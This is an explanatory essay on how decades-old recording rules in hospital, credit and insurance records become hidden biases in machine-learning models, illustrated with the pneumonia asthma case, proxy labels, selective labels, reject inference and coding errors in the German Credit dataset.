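# Hidden assumptions in old institutional data and how AI models learn them

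## What old institutional records contain and how models learn from them

Banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies keep records for purposes such as sending bills, deciding who qualifies for something, and satisfying regulators. Many now also use those records to train machine-learning models, which are computer programs that find statistical patterns in past cases and use them to make predictions about new ones. Every record follows *recording rules*, the forms, laws, payment rules and habits that determine what is recorded and in what categories. Some of these rules are decades old. The model receives the entries without the rules behind them, so it can learn the effect of an old policy as though it were a fact about people. An *inherited specification error* is a mismatch, caused by a past recording rule, between what people want a model to predict and what its records measure.

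### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the most accurate models were neural networks, whose predictions come from hundreds of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. The team also tried a less accurate program that produced if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues give an example in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995): if the systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk.

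This program unexpectedly produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying. The researchers took the rule to the project's physicians, who considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the physicians decided the pattern was probably real. They reasoned that asthmatic patients watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals tended to admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be checked against the data and rests on the physicians' judgment, because none of the 46 recorded patient characteristics covers intensive care.

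A hospital that used such a model for triage would have treated asthma as a reason to send patients home, withdrawing the care that had kept their death rate low. No patient was harmed, because the team never used the neural networks. The researchers reasoned that if the rule program had found the asthma pattern, the networks had certainly found it too, along with others that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression, an older method that gives each characteristic one visible weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a researcher could change that weight from negative to zero or above.

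Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a method that is both accurate and readable. Their model adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, and from a few pairs of characteristics:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The predicted chance of death is then 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance, and each further point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Every f is a curve on a graph, so a physician can inspect it. The asthma curve again wrongly showed a lower risk of death. So did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Risk also jumped slightly at age 67, which the researchers thought might reflect retirement at around 65 and the accompanying changes in health insurance and daily activity.

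An expert repairs such a model by deleting or redrawing a curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes researchers doing this on a video call with a physician. They removed the effect of asthma, so that having the condition no longer changed the prediction, and called the edit conservative because the true risk for asthmatics may well be above average.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) object in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that this kind of edit treats only a symptom. The model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive if sent home. After the asthma weight is changed, every other prediction still estimates survival with hospital care. The objection is sound, and the chest-pain and lung-disease curves support it. The edit was still worth making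 because it removed a known danger, but the model was still based on data about hospital care.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues explain in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) that a company called MediQual collected the data from 78 hospitals, mainly to compare their death rates after *risk adjustment*, a correction for how ill each hospital's patients were. This comparison did not require records of patients who stayed at home, so the data could not show how likely those patients were to die. Cooper and colleagues recognised this gap and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption was false for asthmatics. Their low death rate in hospital would be harmless in a model built for other uses, and Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside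 money for future care would want the model to include it.

### Four kinds of record

The MediQual database was a digest of hospital charts, whose modern counterpart is the *electronic health record*. Clinicians, laboratories and registration clerks fill it in during a patient's care with notes, medications, vital signs, test results and diagnoses. In *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research*, Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021) trace its design to billing, scheduling and clinical record keeping. The record often has no reliable place for income, education and occupation, which matter a great deal to health. Hospitals cannot easily redesign it, because billing, pharmacy and laboratory systems read its fields and years of past entries follow the existing layout.

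Billing staff turn part of the health record into an *insurance claim*, a request for payment that lists the patient's diagnoses and the care provided. Each diagnosis appears as a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a catalogue that the World Health Organization maintains and that US providers use in an adapted version. The code is there to justify payment and describes the patient only indirectly. Doctors sometimes enter a "rule-out" code to justify a test for a disease that the patient turns out not to have, and many real conditions never receive a code. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein cite a study of allergic drug reactions in which only 46% of the patients whose codes indicated a reaction had actually had one. Thousands of providers and insurers depend on the same claim format, so no single party can change it. When the whole US system switched from the ninth revision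 of the ICD to the tenth in the mid-2010s, the change left a break in every long series of claims.

Lenders supply the information in a *credit file*. In *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counted about 10,000 companies that sent monthly updates on more than 1.3 billion accounts to the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, TransUnion and Experian. Each bureau held files on over 200 million adults. A file lists a person's accounts, balances, limits and late payments, as well as any bankruptcies and debts in collection. It leaves out income, assets and the interest rates on loans. The first American credit bureaus, in the late 1800s, kept lists of people who had not repaid local merchants. Landlords, employers and insurers now use the files too, but the files still mostly contain what lenders want to know about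 each other's customers.

Most lenders send their updates in a format called Metro 2, which the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), a trade association, wrote and revises. The Metro 2 manual sets the required fields and the codes for account types, account status and payment history, according to TransUnion's *Getting Started*. The CDIA can add codes at any time. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, in *CDIA and Metro 2 Approve New Special Comment Code for Debt Settlement* (2026), reported a new one, DS, for customers in a for-profit debt settlement programme. Lenders may not use it for debt management plans or credit counselling. Nobody can therefore tell from the absence of DS on a 2020 account whether the customer was settling debts, though its absence on a later account may be informative. Outsiders can have trouble learning such details because the CDIA lets only employees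 of certain companies, including those that report data in the format, have access to it, according to its *Metro 2® Format for Credit Reporting*.

An agent or underwriter fills in the *insurance policy file* from the customer's application. It records the coverage, the limit, and the class and territory that set the price. The insurer needs it to charge the right premium and, later, to settle what it owes. This file can stay in use longer than the other three records, because a life insurance policy may run for fifty years and the company must be able to read its original terms throughout. An insurer that moves to a new computer system often converts the old codes instead of asking customers the questions again. A class that an underwriter assigned under a 1970s manual can then appear in the same column as one assigned last year.

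### From a record to a prediction

A model receives these records as a table, with a row for each person and a column for each field. The *schema* is the fixed list of fields and the values each may take. In the pneumonia data, the schema allowed only "yes" or "no" for asthma, so a doctor could not record a suspicion of asthma. The *code table* lists what each stored code means, and without it a reader cannot interpret a value such as DS.

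The *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In the pneumonia study, it was a field called vital status. Cooper and colleagues counted a patient as alive if the hospital had discharged or transferred them, or if they were still in hospital after 60 days, so a patient who went home and died the same night counted as alive.

A label is often a *proxy*, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) argues that the physicians wanted to know each patient's risk of death if all patients received the same care, but their data recorded deaths under the care each patient actually got. The death counts were accurate, so better record keeping would not have closed the gap. Researchers call a systematic gap of this kind *label bias*.

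Researchers test a model on rows they have set aside. The pneumonia team fitted its models to data from 9,847 patients, the *training data*, and tested them on data from 4,352 others, the *held-out data*. A model that had only memorised its training cases would do badly on the held-out ones. But the team had split a single database at random, so both parts followed the same recording rules, and a model that had learned one of those rules would easily pass the test.

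Researchers in this field often use two measures of success, AUROC and calibration. *AUROC* is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readable model of Caruana and colleagues reached 0.857, so given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 times in 100. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should die. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. One that gave every pneumonia patient the same 11% risk would be well calibrated overall, since about 11% of them died, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Neither measure would have exposed the asthma problem, because both compare predictions with the recorded label, and in the records asthmatics did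 die less often.

### Errors, unjust histories and forgotten rules

People who call old data "biased" or "dirty" may mean several things. The simplest is a wrong entry. A clerk mistypes a birth date, or a credit bureau puts one person's debt in the file of someone with a similar name. According to the CFPB, consumers contacted the three bureaus about 8 million times in 2011 to dispute items in their files. A wrong entry has a correct value, and someone who finds it can fix the record.

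An entry can also accurately record an unjust past. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) discusses Black patients in the United States whose hearts stop outside a hospital. Bystanders are less likely to attempt resuscitation, ambulances take longer, and those who reach a hospital are less likely to get urgent treatment. A model that learned from these patients' records might attribute their poor odds of survival to race, and doctors who relied on it might give up on such patients sooner. Correcting the records would not help, because the deaths happened as recorded.

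The meaning of a field in an old record can depend on a rule that its present users have forgotten or never knew. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues noticed an odd curve for heart rate. The value was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range where most people's heart rates fall. They inferred that the database stored normal rates as zero, and called this a surprising aspect of the data. Eighteen years earlier, Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, had explained in a table footnote that MediQual stored a zero both when a finding was normal and when the chart did not mention it.

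Every zero was correct under that rule, but the model drew a medical conclusion from the zeros that partly reflected how the records were kept. It gave a lower risk to patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the researchers suspected that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked well. This is called *informative missingness*, where the absence of a value carries information because somebody decided whether to record it. The pattern would mislead in a hospital that tested everyone or left unmeasured values blank. The asthma field followed the same rule, so its "no" included every patient whose chart didn't mention asthma.

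These categories overlap. A forgotten rule can create plain errors when an analyst reads old codes using a newer code list. In the ninth revision of the ICD, V10 meant a personal history of cancer, but in the tenth it means a cyclist hurt in a collision with a pedestrian or an animal. A recording habit can also be unjust. In a study of almost 25,000 intensive-care patients that El Mir and colleagues cite, English speakers had their blood sugar measured 8% more often than other patients. The reviewers suggest that staff may skip a night-time test if it requires finding an interpreter. An analyst unaware of this habit could take frequent testing as a sign of severe illness and so underestimate how ill the least-tested patients were.

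In the asthma case, the deaths were counted correctly and the hospitals were right to treat asthmatics aggressively, so there was neither error nor injustice. Tal notes that a label often differs from what its users want precisely because medical staff did their job well. In that database, "survived" meant "survived with the care that hospitals gave to patients like this one", but no field recorded that care.

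## Theory: how a recording rule becomes a learned rule

The database in the pneumonia study held a different quantity from the one the physicians wanted, so the two need separate symbols. Y* is the true quantity that people want to predict, such as a patient's risk of dying if sent home, and Y is the label in the records. X is a person's recorded features, such as age or account balance. R is 1 if somebody recorded a particular value and 0 otherwise, and k is the recording rule in force at the time. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same Y* and Y to analyse prediction tools that advise doctors, judges and caseworkers.

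Training turns these ingredients into predictions by averaging. Suppose ten borrowers have identical features and three of them defaulted. The model has to give all ten the same number. If training penalises the square of each miss, the number with the smallest total penalty is the average of their labels, 0.3. The usual penalty for yes-or-no outcomes leads to the same answer. With enough records, a flexible model therefore approaches

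f(x) = E_k[Y | X = x, R = 1]

In words, this is the average recorded label, under rule k, among people with features x whose outcome somebody recorded. The model's users want E[Y* | X = x], the average true quantity among everyone with those features. The difference is the sum of two gaps:

measurement gap = E_k[Y | x, R = 1] − E[Y* | x, R = 1]

selection gap = E[Y* | x, R = 1] − E[Y* | x]

The measurement gap arises because the label differs from the true quantity, and the selection gap arises because people with a recorded outcome differ from everyone else. Adding more records of the same kind shrinks neither gap and only makes the model's estimate of the wrong average more precise. The rule k also affects the features, since a person's codes and blank fields come from the same forms as the label.

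### A proxy label

Suppose a health programme offers extra care to the people who need it most. It serves two groups of equal size, and a tenth of each group is at each level of need from 1 to 10. The records contain no measure of need, so the programme predicts yearly cost instead. Members of group A cost 1,000 per point of need. Members of group B find it harder to get care, so they cost only 700 per point. The programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least 7,000.

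Members of group A qualify with a need of 7 or more, so 40% of the group qualify. Members of group B qualify only with a need of 10, so 10% do. A member of group B with a need of 9 costs 6,300 and does not qualify, while a member of group A with a need of 7 does. Overall, the programme admits a quarter of the population. If it filled the same number of places by need, it would admit 25% of each group: everyone at 9 or 10 and half of those at 8.

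Every cost in this example is correct, and a model that predicted each bill exactly would admit these same people. A real hospital programme also used cost as its label.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias by how often the recorded label matches the true one. There is bias if

P(Y = Y* | group A) ≠ P(Y = Y* | group B)

With cost counted in thousands, the two always match in group A and never match in group B. The definition is narrower than everyday usage, because a label that was wrong equally often in both groups would pass, even if its errors were large.

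Li and colleagues trace label bias to three sources. In a *construct gap*, the label measures something other than what matters, as cost does here. They note that this often happens when organisations reuse stored data for a purpose nobody had in mind when collecting it. *Label measurement bias* arises when the label is meant to measure the right quantity but the instrument is less accurate for some people. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. *Human labelling bias* arises when the people assigning labels judge some groups more harshly.

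Random errors are less of a worry. Suresh and Guttag (2019) write in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that, with enough data, a model trained on records with random noise learns the same parameters as one trained on correct records. This is true of random errors in a numerical label, which average out, but random errors in a feature make that feature look less important than it is, however many records there are.

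Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two imaginary engineers. One finds that a smile detector often misses women's smiles, adds more photographs of women, and solves the problem. The other has a hiring model, trained on people's ratings of candidates, that rarely recommends women. Adding more women to the data changes nothing, because their ratings come from the same process.

### A code that merges categories

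A code table may give several conditions a single code. For people with code c, the model then learns

E_k[Y | c] = Σ_j P_k(j | c) · E[Y | j]

This is an average over the merged conditions j, weighted by how common each one was in the training records. Suppose a code covers a condition with a 20% risk of death and another with a 4% risk, and a quarter of the patients under the code have the more dangerous one. The model predicts the average risk, 8%, for all of them, though each patient's risk is either 20% or 4%. If the more dangerous condition later makes up half the cases, the correct average rises to 12%, but the model still predicts 8%. The code can't distinguish the conditions, though other features may help. The zeros in the pneumonia database were a merged code of this kind, because they stood for both normal and unmentioned findings.

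Merging can do more damage in a label. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. They used records of acute coronary syndrome, an umbrella diagnosis for a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. It includes both heart attacks that leave clear marks on an ECG and unstable angina, which may leave none.

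The researchers then applied the models to emergency patients whom doctors had not sent for further heart tests, and checked who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. Models trained on particular types of heart attack reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. One trained on unstable angina reached 0.31, which means it tended to rank patients who had an event below those who didn't. The model trained on the umbrella diagnosis had learned both patterns and reached 0.52, barely better than guessing.

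### Missing values that carry information

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 10% are ill. Doctors order a blood test for 80% of the ill patients, because they look unwell, and for 10% of the well ones. The test field then has an entry for 170 patients, 80 of whom are ill, and is empty for 830, 20 of whom are ill. A model that sees only whether the field has an entry learns that a filled-in field means a 47% risk and an empty one a 2.4% risk. It has not used a single test result. The same answer follows from the odds of illness among tested patients:

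(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.80 / 0.10) = 0.89

The odds that a tested patient is ill are the odds before testing, multiplied by how many times likelier doctors are to test an ill patient than a well one. Odds of 0.89 to 1 mean a 47% chance.

While doctors keep to this habit, the predictions are accurate, with an AUROC of 0.85. Suppose the hospital then starts testing everyone on admission. Every field now has an entry, so the model assigns everyone a 47% risk. Patients' health hasn't changed, but the model predicts 470 cases among the next 1,000 patients when there are 100. Its AUROC drops to 0.5 because it gives everyone the same score. A real model would also use the test results and other features, which would usually reduce the error.

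### Outcomes that past treatment changed

Institutions often act on people before the outcome arrives. Let D be 1 for people who received some treatment and 0 for the rest. Each person has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and nobody ever observes both. The records contain

Y = D · Y(1) + (1 − D) · Y(0)

A model trained on records of both treated and untreated people learns a mix of their outcomes, in proportions set by past decisions about whom to treat. If a treatment works and goes mainly to people at high risk, those people look safe in the records, as the asthmatic patients did.

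Guerdan and colleagues point out that users usually want to predict only one of the two outcomes. A school that offers tutoring wants to know who would fail without it, which is Y(0). A lender wants to know who would repay if given a loan, which is Y(1). They cite research showing that models that ignore the difference underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from help.

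An institution's action can also make the outcome worse. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, compared consumers on either side of a 14-day cut-off that affects how many lenders' enquiries count towards a credit score. One more counted enquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Consumers with clean records defaulted no more often as a result, but among those with earlier negative entries, defaults rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in this second group is self-fulfilling. This raises the score's measured accuracy on metrics such as AUROC, because a default that a low score helped to cause counts as a successful prediction.

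Treatment can also leave a patient without a usable outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. For the others, the researchers asked experts to estimate what would have happened. These estimates are imperfect, but without them the model could be tested only on patients whose outcome is certain.

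### Outcomes known only for some people

*Selective labels* are outcomes known only for people whom a past decision let through. Bail is the standard example. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done on release (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists other examples in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, lending and financial auditing.

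How much harm this does depends on why the labels are missing. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, apply three standard categories to lending:

- *Missing completely at random*: the lender approves people by lottery, so P(R = 1 | X, Y*) = P(R = 1).
- *Missing at random*: the decision depends only on recorded features, so P(R = 1 | X, Y*) = P(R = 1 | X).
- *Missing not at random*: the decision also depends on something outside the records that is related to repayment.

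If labels are missing at random, the selection gap is zero wherever the lender approved at least some applicants. If a loan officer rejected applicants because of court judgments that are missing from the model's data, the gap is no longer zero. *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2005) describes this as omitted-variable bias. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when a judge knew things that the records lack, the data determine only a range for a model's accuracy and fairness.

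Hidden information can even reverse a prediction, as happened with the unstable angina model. Schubert and colleagues explain that doctors seldom send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, unless something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test. The ECG model is given neither. Many of the catheterised patients with normal ECGs therefore turn out to be ill. As in the blood-test example, testing multiplies the odds of hidden disease by the ratio of the two testing rates, and that ratio can be largest where the ECG looks normal. A model trained on catheterised patients can then learn that a normal ECG is a danger sign.

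Schubert and colleagues also trained three ECG models on catheterised patients at an American hospital to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. The models reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 in that group. Across 65,854 emergency visits by untested patients, their AUROC for cardiac events within 30 days was only 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. The researchers used a different outcome for this group because nobody knows which untested patients needed a stent, and that difference could account for part of the drop. But the heart-attack models predicted the same 30-day outcome well in the same patients, so it was predictable from an ECG. In the researchers' simulations, the reversal appeared only when testing was selective and some of the disease was invisible to the model.

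Selection also undermines attempts to make a model fair, as Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. Suppose a lender has held one group to a harsher standard. The members it approved are unusually reliable, so their scores are higher than those of the group as a whole. If a developer then uses only approved borrowers to set cut-offs meant to give good borrowers in both groups an equal chance of approval, the cut-off for the harshly treated group will be too high. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness falls on the same group. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, that group's cut-off was too high at every setting.

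A deployed model can prolong the problem because its approvals determine whose outcomes the next model learns from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple case in which the decision-maker ends up observing only one kind of applicant with one kind of outcome, and learns nothing about anyone else.

### Reject inference

Credit scorers have tried for decades to infer whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called *reject inference*. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant a defaulter. *Hard cutoff augmentation* scores rejected applicants with a model trained on accepted borrowers, then labels each one good or bad according to a cutoff score. *Parcelling* sorts them into score bands and assumes a higher default rate in each band than accepted borrowers in that band had. *Reweighting* gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble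 rejected applicants, without assigning outcomes to the rejected applicants themselves. The *Heckman model*, borrowed from economics, estimates acceptance and repayment together to correct for unobserved factors that affect both.

Researchers still disagree about whether any of this helps. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviewed earlier work and reported that no study of reweighting by the probability of acceptance had found a significant improvement. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some researchers attribute any benefit to chance, while others report moderate gains.

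One reason for the disagreement is that most studies tested their methods on accepted borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. It had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some that it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 it had accepted in the usual way. On the random sample, the methods performed as follows:

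| Training method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 |
| Heckman model (best version) | 0.803 |
| Parcelling | 0.804 |
| Reweighting | 0.804 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 |

Kozodoi and colleagues propose bias-aware self-learning, which labels only the rejected applicants with the most extreme scores, retrains the model, and repeats until performance stops improving. Their results come from a single lender with very high default rates, and they themselves describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

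Measuring the model's performance properly brought a larger gain. AUROC estimates from tests on accepted loans were off by about 0.12. Averaging over plausible outcomes for rejected applicants reduced the error to about 0.01.

Few lenders approve any loans at random, and those that don't may have no way to correct the model. One proposed solution is to use a *shadow variable*, a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the decision to lend. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examined a 2013 study, co-authored by Bücker, that tried this with 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted.

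The 2013 study used the number of months at the current address because it had almost no bearing on acceptance. Bücker found that this was also true for repayment, where it scored 0.33 on a scale with a conventional minimum of 10. Of the 13 characteristics, only the credit bureau score passed that minimum, but it was also among the strongest influences on acceptance.

Bücker argues that this was bound to happen because a lender that wants to avoid defaults will use whatever predicts them, so any characteristic that helps predict repayment has already influenced acceptance. The same pattern appears in the 2014 records of Lending Club, an American online lender, where the credit score influenced acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment. No funded borrower had a score below 662, whereas 66% of declined applications did. The lender therefore has no repayment outcomes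 for people with scores below 662, and any prediction about them is an extrapolation.

Bücker treats the German bank's labels as missing not at random by construction, because the bank rejected the applicants it thought most likely to default. Under the definitions that Kozodoi and colleagues use, the labels would be missing at random if the bank had decided purely on 13 recorded characteristics. The records cannot show whether it did, because they do not include any hidden influences on its decisions.

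### Why held-out records cannot reveal the error

Held-out rows follow the same recording rule as the training rows. A test on them compares f(X) with Y where R is 1 and does not use Y*. In the blood-test example, data from another 1,000 patients from the same period would confirm both the 47% and the 2.4%.

In the cost example, a developer who compared models on held-out costs would choose the wrong one. A model that valued each point of need at 1,000 for everyone would treat the groups equally, but it would overestimate every bill in group B and so score worse than a model that predicted every bill exactly.

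Guerdan and colleagues argue that the link between Y and Y* is an assumption made before training, so good results on held-out labels cannot support it. They recommend the *Oracle Test*, a thought experiment from child welfare research that involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and asking what concerns remain. In the cost example, the perfect model still admits 40% of one group and 10% of the other.

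Measured fairness can even improve while real fairness gets worse. Li and colleagues took US census records from 1994, with income above $50,000 as the recorded label. They then invented a true label by raising women's rate of positive labels to match men's. Starting from ten labelled people, they added as many as 200 more, using a method designed to improve both accuracy and equality between the sexes. As labels were added, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the true ones. The recorded labels made women look like the favoured group, so the method corrected in the wrong direction.

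That true label was simulated, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,471 real Twitter posts that people had rated for offensive language. However, they deliberately created a worst case by using only the rating from each post's most biased rater.

Selective labels distort the test in the same way. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on previously accepted loans suggested that about 1.4% of newly approved loans would go bad, but 21% did.

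### Wrong from the start, or wrong after a change

The cost model has a specification error, since it is wrong even about the people whose records trained it, in the same year and under the same recording rule. The blood-test model misgeneralises. It is right about its training population and goes wrong only when the hospital changes its testing policy. Retraining it after a few months of universal testing fixes the problem, because the new version learns that a filled-in field carries no information, but retraining doesn't fix the cost model because new cost records reproduce the error every year.

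Which of the two problems a model has can depend on how it is used. A credit model trained on approved borrowers may be accurate for people the lender would approve anyway. If the lender uses it to score all applicants, its predictions can be wrong from the first day.

Both problems resemble *underspecification*, a term that Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google popularised in 2020. They found that models from the same training process could do equally well on held-out data and still behave differently in use. Suppose the blood-test records also contained a symptom score that predicted illness just as well as the presence of a test. A model relying on symptoms and one relying on filled-in fields would then tie on the held-out data, but only the symptom model would still predict illness if everyone were tested. Underspecification describes this case well but not the cost example, where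 the wrong model clearly does better on the held-out data.

Two papers from 2022, one led by Lauro Langosco and the other by Rohin Shah, describe *goal misgeneralisation* in AI agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The blood-test model fails in a similar way, because two things that occurred together in training later occurred separately.

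The analogy is limited because the game rewarded the agent for the right thing, the coin, whereas the specification in the cost example is wrong. Shah and colleagues chose their examples to show that a correct specification is not enough. The researchers speak of a goal because the agent still ran and jumped skillfully while heading for the wrong place. A risk model only produces a number, and calling that number a goal does not further explain the model's errors.

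### Old problems under a new name?

Statisticians have long had names for these problems. The proxy label and the merged code are forms of measurement error. The blood-test example is a case of *dataset shift*, a change in the statistical pattern of the data between training and use. Causal inference covers the effects of past treatment, and the study of sample selection covers selective labels.

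Existing taxonomies also describe much of this problem. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of bias in a prediction target: outcome measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. Suresh and Guttag identify six sources of harm in building and using a model: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. Li and colleagues' construct gap is closest to inherited specification error, since they too trace it to data that organisations collected for another purpose.

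The objection is largely right about the statistics, since each route reduces to a known problem with a known formula. But no single older name covers all five. In the cost example nothing shifts, so a check for dataset shift would find nothing. In the pneumonia study the hospitals counted deaths correctly, so a search for recording mistakes would have found nothing either. Each of the five routes has a cause outside the data, in a form, a payment rule or a policy that somebody can look up.

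The right correction can depend on that cause. Suppose a hospital using the blood-test model notices that the share of filled-in fields has risen from 17% to 45%. If half of its patients are now ill and doctors order tests as before, a patient with a filled-in field has an 89% risk of being ill. If the hospital has instead begun testing 45% of patients at random and illness is no more common, the risk is 10%. The model gives 47% in both cases, and the share of filled-in fields is the same, but someone who knows the testing policy can tell which correction to make.

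## Evidence from old forms and code tables

To find out what an old field means, a researcher can look for the form people filled in and the code table for their answers. Researchers have done this for a set of German bank loans from the 1970s and for the race codes in Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people. In both cases, the stored values did not mean what many users assumed.

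### The German Credit data

The German Credit data describe 1,000 loans that a German bank made between 1973 and 1975. Each row has 20 characteristics of the borrower and the loan, and a label for whether the borrower kept to the contract. Banks rarely share their records, so the data became a standard test set for credit scoring after the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, released them in 1994. Researchers who study whether models treat groups fairly also adopted them. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found that 35 used German Credit, making it the third most popular of more than 200 datasets.

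The archive's copy came with a code table but no background information. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping compared it with another version of the same data and several other German-language sources, and found that much of the table was wrong. The archive now also holds the corrected data, on a page that reports "severe errors in the coding information" in the older copy (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *South German Credit*, 2019). *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2021) reports that 11 of the 20 characteristics needed correcting.

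One of the variables records whether the borrower was a foreign worker. The code table reversed the two labels, so 963 of the 1,000 borrowers appeared to be foreign workers when only 37 were. The error doesn't affect a model's predictions, because the model only has to distinguish the two values, but it can mislead anyone who interprets the model. A researcher who uses the old table to check whether a model is fair to foreign workers is actually checking how it treats the 963 borrowers who were not foreign workers. Swapping the labels back fixes the error, but leaves only 37 foreign workers to study.

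The error in the field for sex cannot be fixed this way. The bank recorded sex and marital status together, and code 2 covers both single men and women who were not single, so relabeling it cannot separate the two groups. The code table also does not list widows in any of the female categories.

Four more fields look like quantities but hold bracket numbers. A stored 2 in the field for instalments as a percentage of income means the second bracket, not 2%. Somebody transformed the loan amounts with a formula that is now unknown. Whoever assembled the data also oversampled bad loans. They make up 30% of the rows, but the original sources put their share at the bank at around 5%, so a model trained on the data without an adjustment would greatly overestimate the risk of default.

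Correcting the labels did not make every field plausible. In the corrected data, owners of cars, life insurance or real estate defaulted more often than people without such property. Szepannek and Lübke saw no business reason for this and left the property field out of their model. They also removed the field for sex and marital status, and created an artificial gender variable for their fairness tests.

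### How researchers kept using the sex field

Most fairness researchers kept it. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that every study it reviewed treated sex as the *protected attribute* in German Credit, the characteristic by which a model should not discriminate. Researchers obtained it by using the old code table to split the combined field into men and women.

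*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) did this and counted 310 women and 690 men. Of these, 109 women and 191 men defaulted, which gives default rates of 35% and 28%. But the 310 "women" are everyone with code 2, including all the single men. The gap of seven percentage points is a real difference between the codes, but the gap between the sexes may be larger, smaller or reversed, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

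Software made the mistake easy to repeat. AIF360 (AI Fairness 360) is a free toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness in models. An older version of its source code turns codes 1, 3 and 4 into "male" and codes 2 and 5 into "female". It then drops the original field, so a user who accepts the default settings sees a column called "sex" but not the merged code. The current documentation still lists sex as a default protected attribute and the original field as one to drop. AIF360 can also load the data from another public archive, and its documentation for that method again describes men as the privileged group and women as the unprivileged one.

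A package for the statistical language R has the same problem. Its documentation, *Modified German Credit data dataset*, describes a ten-column version of the data with a ready-made column for sex, which it calls the protected group. Another R package has switched to the corrected data, according to rchallenge's *german*.

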